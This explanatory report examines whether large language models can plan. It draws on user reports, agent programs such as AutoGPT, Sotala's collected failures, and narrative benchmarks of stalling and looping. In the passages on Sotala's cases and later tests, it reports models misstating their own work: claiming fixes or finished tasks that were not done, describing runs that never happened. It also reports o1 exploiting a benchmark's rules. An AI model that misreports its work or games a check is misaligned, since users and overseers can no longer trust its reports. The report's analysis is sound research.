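# Can large language models plan and make decisions? The evidence on stalling, looping and failing to move a task or story forward

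## The reported failure and the explanations offered for it

Large language models are computer programs that continue text, and developers use them to build chatbots, story games and automated assistants. Users of these products often report that the model puts off decisions, repeats itself, and fails to move a story or task forward. Some people conclude that language models cannot plan. Others blame users' instructions or the way developers train the models. They disagree partly about the facts and partly about what the word "plan" covers.

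This invented exchange illustrates the complaint. A user asks a model to run a heist story in which four thieves rob a museum, and wants the break-in to happen tonight. The first reply describes a floor plan on a lamplit table, lists three ways in (the roof, the loading dock, a bribed guard) and ends with a question about which one the crew prefers. The user tells the model to choose. The second reply compares the three routes again and adds a fourth, through the sewers. The user writes back, "Pick one and get us inside." In the third reply, the safecracker taps the floor plan and wonders whether the roof is too exposed. After six more replies, the crew is still at the table, although every paragraph is well written.

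This is stalling, which means producing output that leaves the task or story where it was, by deferring, restating or asking instead of acting. A loop is the same text, action or cycle of actions repeated without progress, and the heist is close to one by the third reply. Some questions do help move a task forward. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu et al., 2026) separates epistemic actions, which inspect the world, from ontic actions, which change it. Asking when the guards change shift is epistemic, and it is useful if the answer settles the route. But if the user has just handed a choice back, asking them to choose adds no information that the next step needs.

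### How a language model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It takes in a text, called the prompt, and computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. Software then converts the scores into probabilities, picks one token, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again on the longer text. Raschka explains in *Autoregressive text generation* that the model cannot start on a token before the previous one exists, and that the loop needs a stopping rule.

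Always taking the most probable token is called greedy decoding. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes in *The Surprising Power of Next Word Prediction* that this can produce formulaic or repetitive text, so most chat products add some randomness. As a result, the same heist prompt may stall on one run and reach the vault on the next.

Generating text one token at a time doesn't rule planning in or out, since people also write one word after another. It remains unclear whether the calculation behind each token takes account of where the text should end up.

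Training starts with text prediction. The model predicts the next token in an existing document, and an automatic procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters or weights, to make the right token more probable. A model with only this training does not reliably follow instructions. According to CSET, it would likely produce working code after the line "Now I will write a Python function", but probably not after a polite request for the same function. Post-training, the training after this first phase, turns the model into an assistant or agent. Developers show it examples of instructions being followed properly, then often reward the kinds of answers people prefer.

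Developers train some models further, to write out a long chain of working before they answer. These are called reasoning models. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, describe the usual method as training on worked examples, followed by practice on problems with checkable answers. They treat a reasoning model as a language model with extra post-training. This classification will matter for deciding what counts as "the same design".

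The model keeps no memory between calls. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a function from a prompt to an answer, f(p) → a. The model can use the floor plan and the crew's names in its ninth reply only because the chat software sends the earlier conversation with each new message. A model's context window is the text it can take into account at one time. If a story outgrows the window, the software has to drop or compress something, and the model no longer has access to decisions made in the dropped passages.

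An agent is a language model run repeatedly with tools, so that its outputs have effects and it receives the results. To plan a dinner for forty people, for example, the model writes a request to search for venues, a program runs the search, and the results go into the next prompt. The software that runs this process is called the scaffold (van Duijn and colleagues use the word "harness"). It supplies memory, tools, checks and reminders. For instance, it might keep a list of finished steps and add a line to the prompt if the invitations have not gone out.

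### Four things that "cannot plan" runs together

When people complain that a model "cannot plan", they may mean that it fails to make a plan, choose between options, carry out many steps, or keep going without being pushed. A model can have one of these failures without the others, as the heist shows.

A plan is a sequence of actions meant to turn a starting situation into one that meets a goal. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues adopt the formal definition used in research on automated planning. A planning task consists of a set of situations S, a set of actions A, a starting situation s₀, a set of goal situations G, and a rule γ that gives the situation resulting from each action. The rule is undefined where an action is impossible. A plan a₁, …, aₙ is valid if γ(sₜ₋₁, aₜ) is defined at every step and the last situation, sₙ, is in G. A model might write a heist story in which the crew goes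 over the roof, opens the vault and drives off, although the vault needs a code that nobody has obtained. This plan is invalid because the crew cannot open the vault. The story still moves quickly and commits to every action, so the model has failed only at planning.

In the invented exchange, the model fails to choose. Its four routes may all be sound, and it might write an excellent break-in if given any one of them, but it never picks one and drops the rest. Being better at inventing routes would not help here, and could make matters worse by adding a fifth.

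Execution means carrying out a plan step by step while keeping track of the current situation. Suppose the model has picked the loading dock and laid out twelve sound steps. In step four the safecracker stays outside as lookout, but in step nine she is kneeling at the vault door. The model made a choice and planned well, but it lost track of the situation. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) similarly distinguish selecting a suitable plan from executing it faithfully, and note that final success or failure does not show which of the two went wrong.

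Persistence differs from the others. In a chat, a model may write one correct step each time the user types "go on", then stop. This is simply how the software works, because the stopping rule ends the reply and nothing runs until the next message arrives. In an agent, the scaffold can restart the model at once, so a lack of persistence shows up in other ways. For example, the model may say a dinner is organised when only the venue is booked, or ask for permission at every stage.

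It is unclear whether a lack of persistence counts as a lack of ability, a question philosophers faced before language models existed. On one traditional account, someone has an ability if they would succeed on trying. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* reports Keith Lehrer's objection that a person with a pathological aversion to red sweets would take one if he chose to, but is unable to take one because he cannot make that choice. A model that performs every step once started, but never starts, raises the same difficulty, though the parallel is loose because we need not assume that models make choices in the human sense. The gap is a nuisance for a user who can type "go on", but it makes the task fail when an agent is running overnight.

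### Three explanations

The missing-ability explanation is that the model cannot plan, and that no prompting or further training within the same design would change this. On this view, the heist reads well because the model has learned from many heist stories, and the model stalls when it would have to work out consequences to choose the next move.

Prompting shortfall is the explanation that the model can already plan, but the request or the surrounding software doesn't prompt it to do so. The Stanford Encyclopedia distinguishes between general and specific ability. A trained tennis player with no racquet or court nearby has the general ability to serve but lacks the specific ability, because she is in no position to serve now. A model asked to "run a heist story" may be in a similar position, because the request doesn't specify whether the model or the user should make the decisions.

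According to the training-shortfall explanation, the same kind of model would plan if its training had rewarded making progress. Post-training may have favoured replies that individually please a reader. A tidy list of options can do that even when the story has not advanced for an hour.

The three lead to different expectations, set out below in their plain forms.

| Explanation | If the prompt or scaffold changes | If the same design gets further training | If the problem is unfamiliar |
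|---|---|---|---|
| Missing ability | Little real gain, unless the new prompt or software supplies the plan itself | Gains on problems like those in training, fading outside them | Failure returns |
| Prompting shortfall | Large gain with the weights untouched | Little training needed, mainly to make the good behaviour the default | Success carries over while the prompt stays suitable |
| Training shortfall | Partial gain, with drift back into stalling | Large gain once reward depends on progress | Success carries over as far as the training was varied |

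Success with a better prompt is evidence of a prompting shortfall only if the prompt leaves the planning to the model. "Choose a route yourself, and end every reply with the crew somewhere new" does so, but with "Go over the roof at two, cut the alarm, take the east stairs", the user has already written the plan and the model only has to narrate it.

A scaffold raises the same problem on a larger scale. If it hands the task to a separate planning program and the model only translates the request, the planning happens outside the model. van Duijn and colleagues observe that adding a harness may give the whole system a capacity that the bare model lacks. That is enough for someone who wants the dinner organised, but anyone making a claim about what language models can do has to say whether they mean the model or the system. Many disagreements on this subject arise because people don't say which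 they mean.

Further training is harder to read than it looks, because it can do two things. It can teach the model something new, or it can bring out an ability that was already there and seldom showed. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, point out that the two cases can start from identical performance. So a model that stops stalling after more training fits training shortfall, but prompting shortfall fits too: perhaps the training did what a good prompt would have done. Their proposal is to measure how much usable information the training wrote into the model:

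EDL = Σᵢ [ℓ(θᵢ₋₁; xᵢ, yᵢ) − L_test(θ*)]

Here ℓ is the model's error on training example i just before it learns from that example. The less probable the model rated the right answer, the larger the error. L_test(θ*) is the finished model's average error on new examples. The formula adds up, over all the training examples, how much ℓ exceeds that average. Bringing out a latent ability may take very little data, while teaching a new one requires adding structure the model lacks. Donoway and colleagues warn, however, that a model also improves quickly at first when it is only learning the expected format of the answers, which is different from acquiring the capability.

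Unfamiliar problems can help show whether a model is working out the consequences of actions or relying on remembered examples. Researchers often create them by obfuscation, replacing the meaningful names in a planning problem with arbitrary ones while keeping its structure. "Open the vault" becomes a nonsense verb applied to a nonsense noun, but the rules about what must come first stay the same. A model that works out consequences should still succeed, so a drop in success suggests that it was relying on memory. But obfuscation may also make the problem harder because the model has to remember what each nonsense word does, so the drop alone doesn't prove that the model can't plan.

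Each side can also explain away any result that counts against it. Someone who blames a prompting shortfall can answer any failure by saying that nobody has found the right prompt yet. Someone who blames missing ability can attribute any success to something similar in the training text, or say that a reasoning model no longer has the same design. These replies are sometimes correct, but they make an explanation untestable unless its defenders say beforehand what result would count against it. Millière and Rathkopf's description supports counting reasoning models as the same design, because if post-training makes the difference, a success by a reasoning model is evidence about what the design can do.

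More than one of these explanations could be true of the same model. It might be reluctant to choose because of post-training and lose track of the lookout because of a real limit on execution, while a scaffold that prompts it to "continue" might be enough to make it persist.

### Why a single case settles little

The transcript of the stalled heist would look the same whether the model cannot plan, can plan but took the request as an invitation to brainstorm, or learned in training to leave decisions with the user. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) argues that an isolated failure rarely rules out a capability when something else explains the failure better. Its example is the difficulty models have had with letters in the word "strawberry". A model may receive that word as a few chunks rather than as separate letters, which would make the trouble closer to poor eyesight than to poor reasoning.

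Psychologists and linguists call a system's underlying capacity competence and its expression on a given occasion performance. Millière and Rathkopf list three ways in which a language model's performance can fall short of its competence. First, the task may carry an extra demand unrelated to the skill being tested, such as a heist prompt that also requires four distinct accents and a strict word limit. Second, the model may have too little room for computation, as when it must answer at once but would have succeeded if it had written out some working first. Third, one process in the network may interfere with another that would have solved the problem. A habit of deferring to the user could conceivably interfere in this way, though showing this would require examining the inside of the network.

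The failure may also be due to chance. A model that gets the crew into the museum in nine runs out of ten will still leave them at the table in the tenth, and a user who tries only once may get that run. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a good golfer who misses an easy putt despite having the ability to make it.

Its companion case is the philosopher Anthony Kenny's hopeless darts player, who hits the bullseye once and could not do it again. A model that finishes a heist story may have been lucky in the same way. It may also have retold one of the many museum robberies in print, or the user's hints may have supplied the plan. *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (2023) warns against relying on single examples for this reason, and recommends varying the tasks, prompts and scenarios.

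If a model produces a valid fifty-step plan for a problem nobody had posed before, with no hints and with arbitrary names throughout, luck is an unlikely explanation. That single success is strong evidence against the claim that such models can never plan, but it doesn't show how far the ability extends. Even a rising score on many problems doesn't settle that. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that such a score may reflect a wider range of successes without competence across the whole family of problems. A model might produce valid plans of ten steps, then thirty, and still lack a method that works for plans of every length.

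Useful evidence therefore consists of success or failure rates over many varied problems, preferably with each step checked, and with the prompt, the scaffold and the training changed one at a time. It also needs the model's name and a date, because results on formal planning problems have changed sharply since 2023.

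## Reports from users, writers and builders of early agents

Most accounts of stalling are case reports from forum posts, hobbyists' guides, and notes by programmers who built something on a language model and watched it get stuck. These reports can establish that a failure happens and show in detail what it looks like, but they are a poor guide to how often it happens, since people rarely write about sessions that went well. Many writers also leave out the model's name, and few change one thing at a time, so the cause usually remains unclear.

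### The agent programs of 2023

The game designer Toran Bruce Richards released AutoGPT in March 2023, weeks after OpenAI launched its model GPT-4. It was one of the first widely used programs to run GPT-4 as an agent. His company, Significant Gravitas, promised on the project page, *Auto-GPT* (2023), that the program would "autonomously achieve whatever goal you set".

As Zvi Mowshowitz described it in *On AutoGPT* (2023), the user typed in a goal, and AutoGPT had GPT-4 write a list of tasks, rank them and carry them out, using a web browser or another tool where necessary. The software kept track of the work in a memory outside the model. GPT-4 then assessed the situation, added new tasks and ranked the list again. BabyAGI, which Yohei Nakajima shared the same year, ran much the same cycle. According to Belcic and Stryker, in *What is BabyAGI?*, it stored the result of each task in a database,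 which it searched for context.

Nothing in this cycle forces the list to shrink, and one finished task can lead to three new ones. The model can avoid repeating a task only if the software puts a usable record of past work into the prompt.

In a post on OpenAI's user forum titled *AutoGPT stuck in brainstorming*, a self-described novice reported asking GPT-3.5, a weaker model than GPT-4, to act as an advertiser for a nonprofit. The model proposed a sensible plan: research the organisation, identify an audience, write slogans, choose media channels, then monitor the campaign. It then ran the research or brainstorming step more than twenty times in a row. The user tried every wording they could think of to get it to the next step, but none worked. One novice's attempts are not a thorough search for a better prompt, however.

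Mowshowitz wrote that AutoGPT had so far accomplished nothing, but conceded that some people found it useful for market research, which GPT-4 could mostly do without the extra software. Otherwise it got distracted, looped and left work half-finished. A journalist at Tom's Hardware (2023) tried AutoGPT and BabyAGI and couldn't find a single practical task that they did well. Analytics India Magazine quoted a Reddit user who complained that the loops also cost money, because every step was a paid call to GPT-4.

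Mowshowitz thought the loops would be "easy enough to fix", and expected further tinkering to show which problems came from the model and which from the scaffold. But users kept reporting loops in later products. In a report that Meta archived in September 2025, a user of its editor for virtual worlds described an agent that endlessly repeated one action and one reply. In *Auto Model Keeps Running in Circles*, a user of the coding tool Cursor described losing days to an agent that repeated its mistakes and broke working code. The user named only the tool's "auto" setting, so it is unclear which model was at fault.

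In another Cursor thread, *Unrecoverable agent model looping detected*, one user blamed the loops on cancelling too many terminal commands in a row, which would make them partly a software fault. Another recommended adding an instruction telling the model not to repeat itself. If that worked, it would suggest the prompts were inadequate, but nobody in the thread compared the two explanations.

### Stories that wait for the player

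People who play stories with language models describe something close to the stalled heist. *Sukino's Guides and Tips for AI Roleplay*, a hobbyist's guide last revised in April 2026, lists common complaints, including "monologues about feelings with no real action" and content repeated from earlier turns. Sukino partly blames players who only react, because their prompts give the model nothing new to build on. The model then returns to earlier material and meanders, or takes over the player's character. Sukino also blames training, saying that developers build these models as work assistants and don't train them to push a story forward unasked.

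As evidence, Sukino offers a session with Mistral Small Instruct 2501, a small model without special training for role-play. Sukino wrote plain, purposeful turns, each with something for the model to build on, and the replies grew longer and more detailed. Because Sukino was supplying the direction, the session shows that a small model can elaborate on a hint, but not whether it could have found a direction by itself.

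To stop repetition, Sukino advises deleting or editing the unwanted passage. Telling the model to stop tends to fail because the passage stays in the context window and keeps influencing every later reply. Players can also switch on a setting that sometimes excludes the most probable words, though this makes the model worse at following instructions. The advice comes from experience over many sessions, without counts, but it suggests that text already in the transcript helps keep some loops going.

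In a 2024 essay on his experiments with role-play, the programmer Ian Bicking writes that chats with a character reach a point where the conversation should end but can't. He could easily get the model to signal a goodbye, but the player then had nowhere to go because the program contained no world outside the conversation. He next built a game with places, dice rolls and an inventory. The player could attempt anything, from looking for a dropped coin to taking over the world, and the model would describe a result. But the software forgot most results, the game had no goals, and the player could "just wander interminably".

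Bicking found several ways to make characters more decisive. He repeated the key instructions at the end of the prompt, had the model write private thoughts before speaking, and replaced old dialogue with summaries that kept the conflicts but not the chatter. He also proposed, but had not built, a separate prompt called the "goalmaster", which would advance the plot by planting secrets and scheduling events behind the scenes. His experience suggests that a story can stall because neither the player nor the software has given it a direction.

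Gwern, in *Better Fiction via Retcon Planning*, has a more specific theory about text adventures. Programs such as AI Dungeon 2 invent a world and plan events forward from it, mostly out of the player's sight. Suppose the hidden plot of a heist game includes a traitor in the crew, but the player decides to quit and open a bakery. The program can contradict what it has established, let the story drift, or force the player back into the heist. Players resent being forced back, and drift leaves them feeling that the story went nowhere.

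Gwern's remedy is to plan backwards. At intervals, the software would keep only what the player has seen and have the model invent several hidden explanations for it, each with a possible future. For example, the bakery might turn out to launder the traitor's money. The software would then pick the best explanation, reduce it to a short description of the world, and discard the detailed future. Gwern thinks models are good at this kind of reinterpretation and weak at simulating a story forwards so that it leads somewhere. He admits that the method would ruin a mystery if it changed the culprit after the player had examined the clues. As far as he knew, nobody had tried it with language models, so his diagnosis is a plausible guess.

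### Kaj Sotala's collection of failures

Kaj Sotala's *Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs* (April 2025) contains the most closely argued set of cases. Sotala named the models he used, unlike most people who complain about them. His first case is a sliding puzzle with six pieces and three empty squares. Each move slides one piece up, down, left or right into an empty square, and the task is to reach the target arrangement in as few moves as possible.

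| Row | Start | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Top | Sun, Leaf, empty | Snake, Star, Flower |
| Middle | Bell, Snake, Star | empty, Sun, empty |
| Bottom | empty, Flower, empty | Leaf, empty, Bell |

The answer is 15. Sun, Snake and Star each have to travel two squares, and Leaf, Bell and Flower each have to travel three. That adds up to 15, and each move brings only one piece one square closer, so no solution is shorter.

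Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, running as a reasoning model, gave a solution in which Snake moved into an occupied square, vanished from the diagram and later reappeared while Star vanished. When Sotala asked about the bad move, Claude reworded the move but left it illegal. DeepSeek R1, o3-mini, GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 all moved a piece diagonally. GPT-4.5 stated that 30 moves was the minimum. Grok 3 stalled after agreeing that its move was illegal, and did not attempt a new solution.

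Sotala then described a larger puzzle of the same kind, without giving any positions, and asked how to find the shortest solution. Claude named a suitable algorithm. When he gave it the original puzzle in the next message, it wrote and ran a program that found the 15-move answer. He says models can often name the best way to solve a problem when asked directly, but fail to use it without that nudge.

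This bears more directly on planning than anything else in the collection. Sotala's question contained no moves or method, and the model's weights stayed the same, so the improvement is what we would expect if the earlier failure came from inadequate prompting. Someone who thinks Claude lacks the ability can reply that the program did the searching, and that Claude never showed it could keep track of the pieces in its own text. That is a fair point about execution, but it doesn't explain why Claude failed to write the program the first time.

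Other reports describe loops. Claude 3.6 Sonnet repeatedly announced that it had found the bug in short scripts it had written, and offered changes that fixed nothing. Eventually Sotala looked for the bug himself and found it in ten minutes. He also retells a story from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who asked OpenAI's o1 to remove an outdated function. Twice o1 returned code that still used the function while stating that it didn't, and then it invented a replacement. Another user repeatedly beat o1 at tic-tac-toe with the same strategy in one chat. In the last game, o1 conceded when it was one move from winning.

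The failures in fiction are different, because the story does move forward. Claude wrote that a character touched an item in her jacket pocket after she had left the jacket in a closet. In a world of people who live for centuries, it gave a teenager "decades" of experience, in one case only about 1,000 tokens after the text had stated her age, which is too soon for the context window to be to blame. It also had two federal agents pose as health inspectors to get into a haunted hospital they had the legal authority to enter.

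Sotala discussed with Claude how a child of two or three thinks, then asked it for a scene with a child that age. Claude made the child far too reflective. In a fresh chat, it judged the same character to be between four and seven years old. It could also rewrite the scene correctly when asked. So, as with the puzzle, Claude had the knowledge to spot the mistake but didn't apply it while writing.

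### A failure to generalise, or a failure to check

Sotala expects that language models could do each of these tasks with a little training. But he argues that they have already had an enormous amount of training on similar tasks, and if that training didn't carry over to a child's puzzle, it probably won't carry over to problems that are really new. He thinks a model applies a familiar pattern, such as undercover agents or a coach who asks several questions at once, without accounting for the specific situation.

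He also said in advance that a later model's success on these exact tasks would not change his mind. His theory was still open to evidence, because he said it would count against the theory if generalisation again improved with model size at the old rate.

Seth Herd, who writes about agents built from language models, replied that people generalise badly too. Undergraduates who have learned to solve a puzzle often fail to use what they learned when the names are changed. People overcome this by thinking carefully and remembering their conclusions. Herd expected add-on memory and training in step-by-step reasoning to let models do the same, without any breakthrough. Sotala answered that he thought a few breakthroughs were still needed, though perhaps only one for the failures in his post.

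Another commenter, who had been studying the same question for months, thought it very hard to tell a basic incapacity from unreliability that keeps shrinking. Trouble tracking a game board looked to him like unreliability. He added that people have often announced a decisive limit and seen the next models pass it. Within four months, models had met most of the strongest challenges he had found. Sotala replied that one could equally say each new release has disappointed the people who expected real novelty from it. Neither history is strong evidence, since each side chooses which predictions to count.

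One reader tried the sliding puzzle using only typed text, with no drawing or copying. He lost track of pieces, confused the current position with the target and kept writing that he had made a mistake. He reached a correct 15-move solution and was 80% confident in it. So part of the difficulty is keeping track of the pieces, which a person would normally do on paper. However, the reader noticed his illegal moves, while the models mostly failed to detect theirs.

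Sotala was at first about 70% confident that reasoning models wouldn't change the overall picture. A commenter suggested that the failures were like optical illusions, which a model might learn to work around if its training gave it feedback on long chains of reasoning. Sotala resisted at first, then wrote that he would consider the question from the opposite angle, and noticed that a model could learn to do the same by asking itself whether anything in its draft was strange or contradicted an earlier fact. Since Claude could often correct a mistake once he pointed it out, a general habit of checking might be enough. He cut his confidence to "something like 30% at most". In this report's terms, he had moved from an explanation close to missing ability towards a training shortfall.

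### What later models did

Readers who retried the puzzle had mixed results. OpenAI's o1 and o3 solved it by writing a search program, and o4-mini-high gave 15 and listed valid moves. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the right search method, described running it without doing so, and answered 23. In August 2025, GPT-5 still lost at tic-tac-toe in the usual way when it answered immediately, while its reasoning version blocked the trap and won. Newer models did not always do better than older ones. In single games of chess, o4-mini-high allowed checkmate within six moves, while the older GPT-4o played 24 decent moves before it lost track of the board.

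*Creative writing with LLMs part 1* (2025) describes Sotala's later experience writing fiction with Claude Opus 4. He says it keeps track of details quite well, but he writes much of the text himself and expects it would do much worse alone. He also says a human partner has the advantage of being able to introduce new directions unprompted. In his sample conversation about a tyrant and his protégé, Claude ends each reply with questions about where the plot should go. Sotala found them useful, and one gave him a better opening. A player who had already asked for a specific event, such as a break-in that night, would call the same habit stalling.

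Nobody appears to have published a rerun of the whole collection on a model from 2026, so it is unknown which of these exact failures current models still show. Sotala expected models to keep improving on benchmarks while producing few novel results, and for mathematics that forecast was wrong. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) reports that a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI solved a famous open problem in mathematics in one attempt in May 2026.

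He had also predicted weak progress where software can't check the answers automatically. Fiction would test that prediction, but a mathematical proof doesn't. Sotala had noticed no clear difference when he turned on Claude's extended reasoning for stories. *Sukino's Findings* advises players to switch the reasoning step off or keep it short, because it usually makes role-play slower and more expensive without improving it.

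## Measured studies of stories, role-play and conversations between models

To test whether a story goes nowhere, researchers first have to define progress in a story. One approach looks for turning points, which permanently change the characters' situation, and for tension that builds before it resolves. Using this approach in *Are Large Language Models Capable of Generating Human-Level Narratives?* (2024), Tian and colleagues found machine-written stories flat compared with human ones. The models they tested are now several generations old. Later studies check whether one event makes the next possible, whether characters act on their intentions, and whether the story stays consistent with what it has established.

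### Plots that a program can check

Wang and Kreminski (2025) took the measures in *Can LLMs Generate Good Stories?* from narrative planning, a field in which programs search for a sequence of character actions that reaches a chosen ending. They asked models for lists of actions instead of prose so that a logic program could check each step against three standards.

The most basic standard is causal soundness, which requires the plot to be a valid plan that reaches the chosen ending. Two actions have a causal link if the earlier one creates a condition the later one needs. In a heist, for example, stealing the code makes it possible to open the vault.

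The test for intention is stricter. Each deliberate action must belong to a series of actions that one character takes to reach a goal. Something earlier in the plot must give the character that goal, every action must lead through causal links to the last one, and the last one must achieve the goal. If a safecracker opens a vault, for example, the plot must give her a reason, such as an order from her boss to fetch a diamond, even if readers could easily guess one.

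A conflict arises when one character's action would ruin another's plan. Suppose action a₁ makes a condition p true, and a later action a₂ depends on p. An action a₀ between them that makes p false would undermine a₂. The plot contains a conflict if a₂ and a₀ each serve a character's goal and at least one of them never takes place. For example, a guard who tries to change the vault code after the crew has stolen it would create a conflict.

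Each standard had its own task, taken from well-known examples in the field. A secret agent has to collect what he needs to pass the guards and kill a mastermind, which takes at least 7 steps. In the Aladdin task, a king must marry Jasmine and a lamp spirit must die. This takes at least 12 steps, and the king has to work by giving orders. In the Western, a parent steals medicine for a child with a snakebite while the sheriff and the shop owner have reasons to interfere. The shortest plot with a conflict has 6 steps. Each model had 30 attempts per task, with these numbers of successes:

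| Task | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o1-mini | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret agent, whole plot at once | 0 | 13 | 26 | 28 | 30 | 30 |
| Secret agent, one action at a time with feedback | 0 | 29 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Aladdin (intention) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 15 | 14 |
| Western (conflict) | 0 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 6 | 20 |

The three models on the right are reasoning models. In the second row, a program carried out each action and reported the new situation, and GPT-4o's successes rose from 13 to 29, so much of its trouble on this task came from losing track of the situation. On larger maps, however, GPT-4o sometimes stalled even with this help because it didn't stick to a choice. Its agent set off for the gun, switched to the key, then went back for the gun, and the plot never reached its goal.

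When models wrote the whole plot at once for a large map, the failed plots usually had the right outline but skipped steps. Most of o1's failed Aladdin plots were causally sound, but characters acted without a motive established in the plot. For instance, Aladdin would kill the dragon because it threatened him, then take the lamp and cast a spell for no established reason. Wang and Kreminski suspect that this comes from the training text, because stories seldom spell out every motive and often leave motives ambiguous on purpose.

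These scores partly measure how well a model applies unusual definitions. Claude 3.7 seems to have done badly on the Western because it misread the rule for actions that fail. In enlarged versions of that task, o1 sometimes exploited the rules by having characters only think about taking the medicine, which counted as a conflict without anyone walking to the shop. Still, two models from 2025 or earlier wrote fully motivated plots in about half their attempts, which suggests that language models can plan a story at least sometimes. The results are weaker evidence of whether they would do so unasked, because the prompt supplied the ending, the permitted actions and the definition of a good plot.

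### Stories with a player

A player makes narrating harder, because the narrator has to respond to unexpected actions while still moving the story forward. Ma, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Stick to the Script?*, built a test of this from 100 film synopses. For each film they prepared the facts true at the start, the important plot steps in order, and a set of commitments. A commitment might be a condition that must hold for part of the story (the player stays undercover until exposed), a required order of events, or something the player must achieve.

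Gemini 2.5 Flash played a difficult player who made accusations without evidence or tried to rush to the end. As auditor, it also checked every reply from the narrator for contradictions and updated the list of facts. A story ended at the first confirmed contradiction, when every required achievement was complete, or after 100 turns.

| Narrator | Average turns | Plot steps reached (%) | Commitments satisfied (%) | Fact conflicts (%) | Commitment conflicts (%) | Player-input conflicts (%) |
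|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 32.9 | 9.9 | 11.2 | 40 | 24 | 31 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 24.8 | 10.6 | 10.9 | 64 | 32 | 11 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 16.8 | 13.2 | 10.6 | 68 | 33 | 26 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 15.9 | 15.4 | 13.4 | 55 | 32 | 23 |
| Grok-4.1-Fast | 7.9 | 12.1 | 10.4 | 65 | 47 | 12 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 2.9 | 10.3 | 5.2 | 66 | 54 | 11 |

The last three columns give the share of stories that ended with each kind of conflict, and a story could have more than one kind. Contradicted facts were the most common, as when a character standing on a bridge was suddenly in a doorway. Narrators also revealed information too early, for example by letting someone name the villain before the story had provided the evidence. Some erased what the player had done. After a player identified a suspect who had been at the scene, one narrator claimed that the suspect had never been there. Others ignored the player's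 actions, for example by continuing as if nobody had activated a self-destruct sequence.

GPT-5.2 lasted longest as a narrator, with 42% of its stories still going after 20 turns, but it covered the smallest share of the plot. DeepSeek-V3.2 lasted half as long but covered one and a half times as much of the plot. Ma and colleagues attribute this to GPT-5.2's more cautious pace. A narrator that lets little happen has fewer chances to contradict anything, so a test that counts how many turns a story lasts can reward stalling.

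In a separate trial with GPT-4o-mini, the player cooperated, which is closer to the situation ordinary users complain about. Stories lasted 46 turns on average, compared with 22 for the difficult player under the same auditor. Nineteen of the 100 stories reached the 100-turn limit without a contradiction, but none of those nineteen completed the achievements required to finish the film plot. GPT-4o-mini is a small, older model, and Ma and colleagues did not repeat the trial with GPT-5.2.

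The researchers also gave GPT-4o-mini HiAgent, a memory system that condenses earlier events. Commitment conflicts fell from 26% to 4%, but player-input conflicts rose from 13% to 38%, probably because the summaries lost details of what the player had just done. The number of completed stories fell from two to none, so better memory of the plot's obligations was evidently not enough to make the narrator fulfil them.

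Huang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *NARRA-Gym for Evaluating Interactive Narrative Agents*, treated stalling as a known problem and built software to prevent it. A user describes a mood or situation, and the model under test turns it into a story world and then runs the story turn by turn. The software checks for recycled phrases, repeated choices and successive story summaries that are nearly the same. After eight exchanges it requires a real change, such as a new place or a revelation, and adds one if the model's reply doesn't include it. From the fourteenth exchange on, it forces a resolution.

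Three judge models scored the stories from 1 to 5. Averaged over eight invented users, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored highest for story quality (3.90), followed by Claude Opus 4.6 (3.48), DeepSeek V4 Pro (3.20), GPT-5.4 (3.17), DeepSeek V3.2 (3.14), Doubao Seed 2.0 (2.73), GLM-5.1 (2.68), Gemini 3.1 Pro (2.56) and Qwen3.5 (2.43). Some episodes were much worse than these averages suggest, with Opus 4.6 ranging from 1.38 to 4.52 depending on the user.

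Since the scaffold pushed every story forward, we can't tell from these scores which models would have stalled without it. A count of how often the software had to intervene for each model would be more useful. Huang and colleagues read 65 of the stories and found that the main weakness was close to the opposite of stalling. For example, a character based on an exhausted new mother might resist comfort, and the story would move her too quickly towards generic progress. The forced pacing may have contributed to this, though they did not run the stories without it. Some scenes need time before the situation changes, and they would score lower on a measure that rewards every change.

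### Who decides whether a story is good

Claude Sonnet 4.6 was one of the three judges and also the highest-scoring storyteller, which raises the possibility of bias. However, Gemini 3.1 Pro was also a judge, and it came second to last as a storyteller. Huang and colleagues also had 12 people try the system with situations of their own, and these people ranked the two Claude models first and second, as the judges had. They rated the stories of Qwen3.5 and Doubao Seed 2.0 more highly than the judges did, so the two groups ordered the middle and bottom of the table differently.

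Human ratings also vary. Wang and Kreminski cite earlier research in which experts gave the same stories substantially different ratings, even with explicit criteria. Checking for contradictions avoids much of this problem. Human experts who reviewed 100 of the results for GPT-4o-mini in the film test disputed only four.

Measured progress through the plot matters most for stalling, but it is less reliable than the measure of fact conflicts. When three different models audited GPT-4o-mini's stories, the share that ended in a fact conflict stayed between 60% and 67%, while measured progress ranged from 7.7% to 16.6%. Ma and colleagues also acknowledge that a story can pass every check and still bore the reader.

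### Models that work together without a human

When a role-play story stalls, the human player may be partly at fault. Researchers can remove the human by connecting models to each other. In *CAMEL* (2023), Li, Hammoud and colleagues had two copies of GPT-3.5 Turbo work on tasks such as building a program to trade shares. One copy played a user who gave instructions one at a time, and the other played an assistant who carried them out.

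Li and colleagues saw four recurring problems. The assistant sometimes started giving instructions, repeated the instruction it had been given, or sent what they call "flake replies", saying it would do something ("I will...") and then not doing it. Some pairs also got stuck thanking each other or saying goodbye. In a few of these exchanges, the loop continued even though the messages mentioned it.

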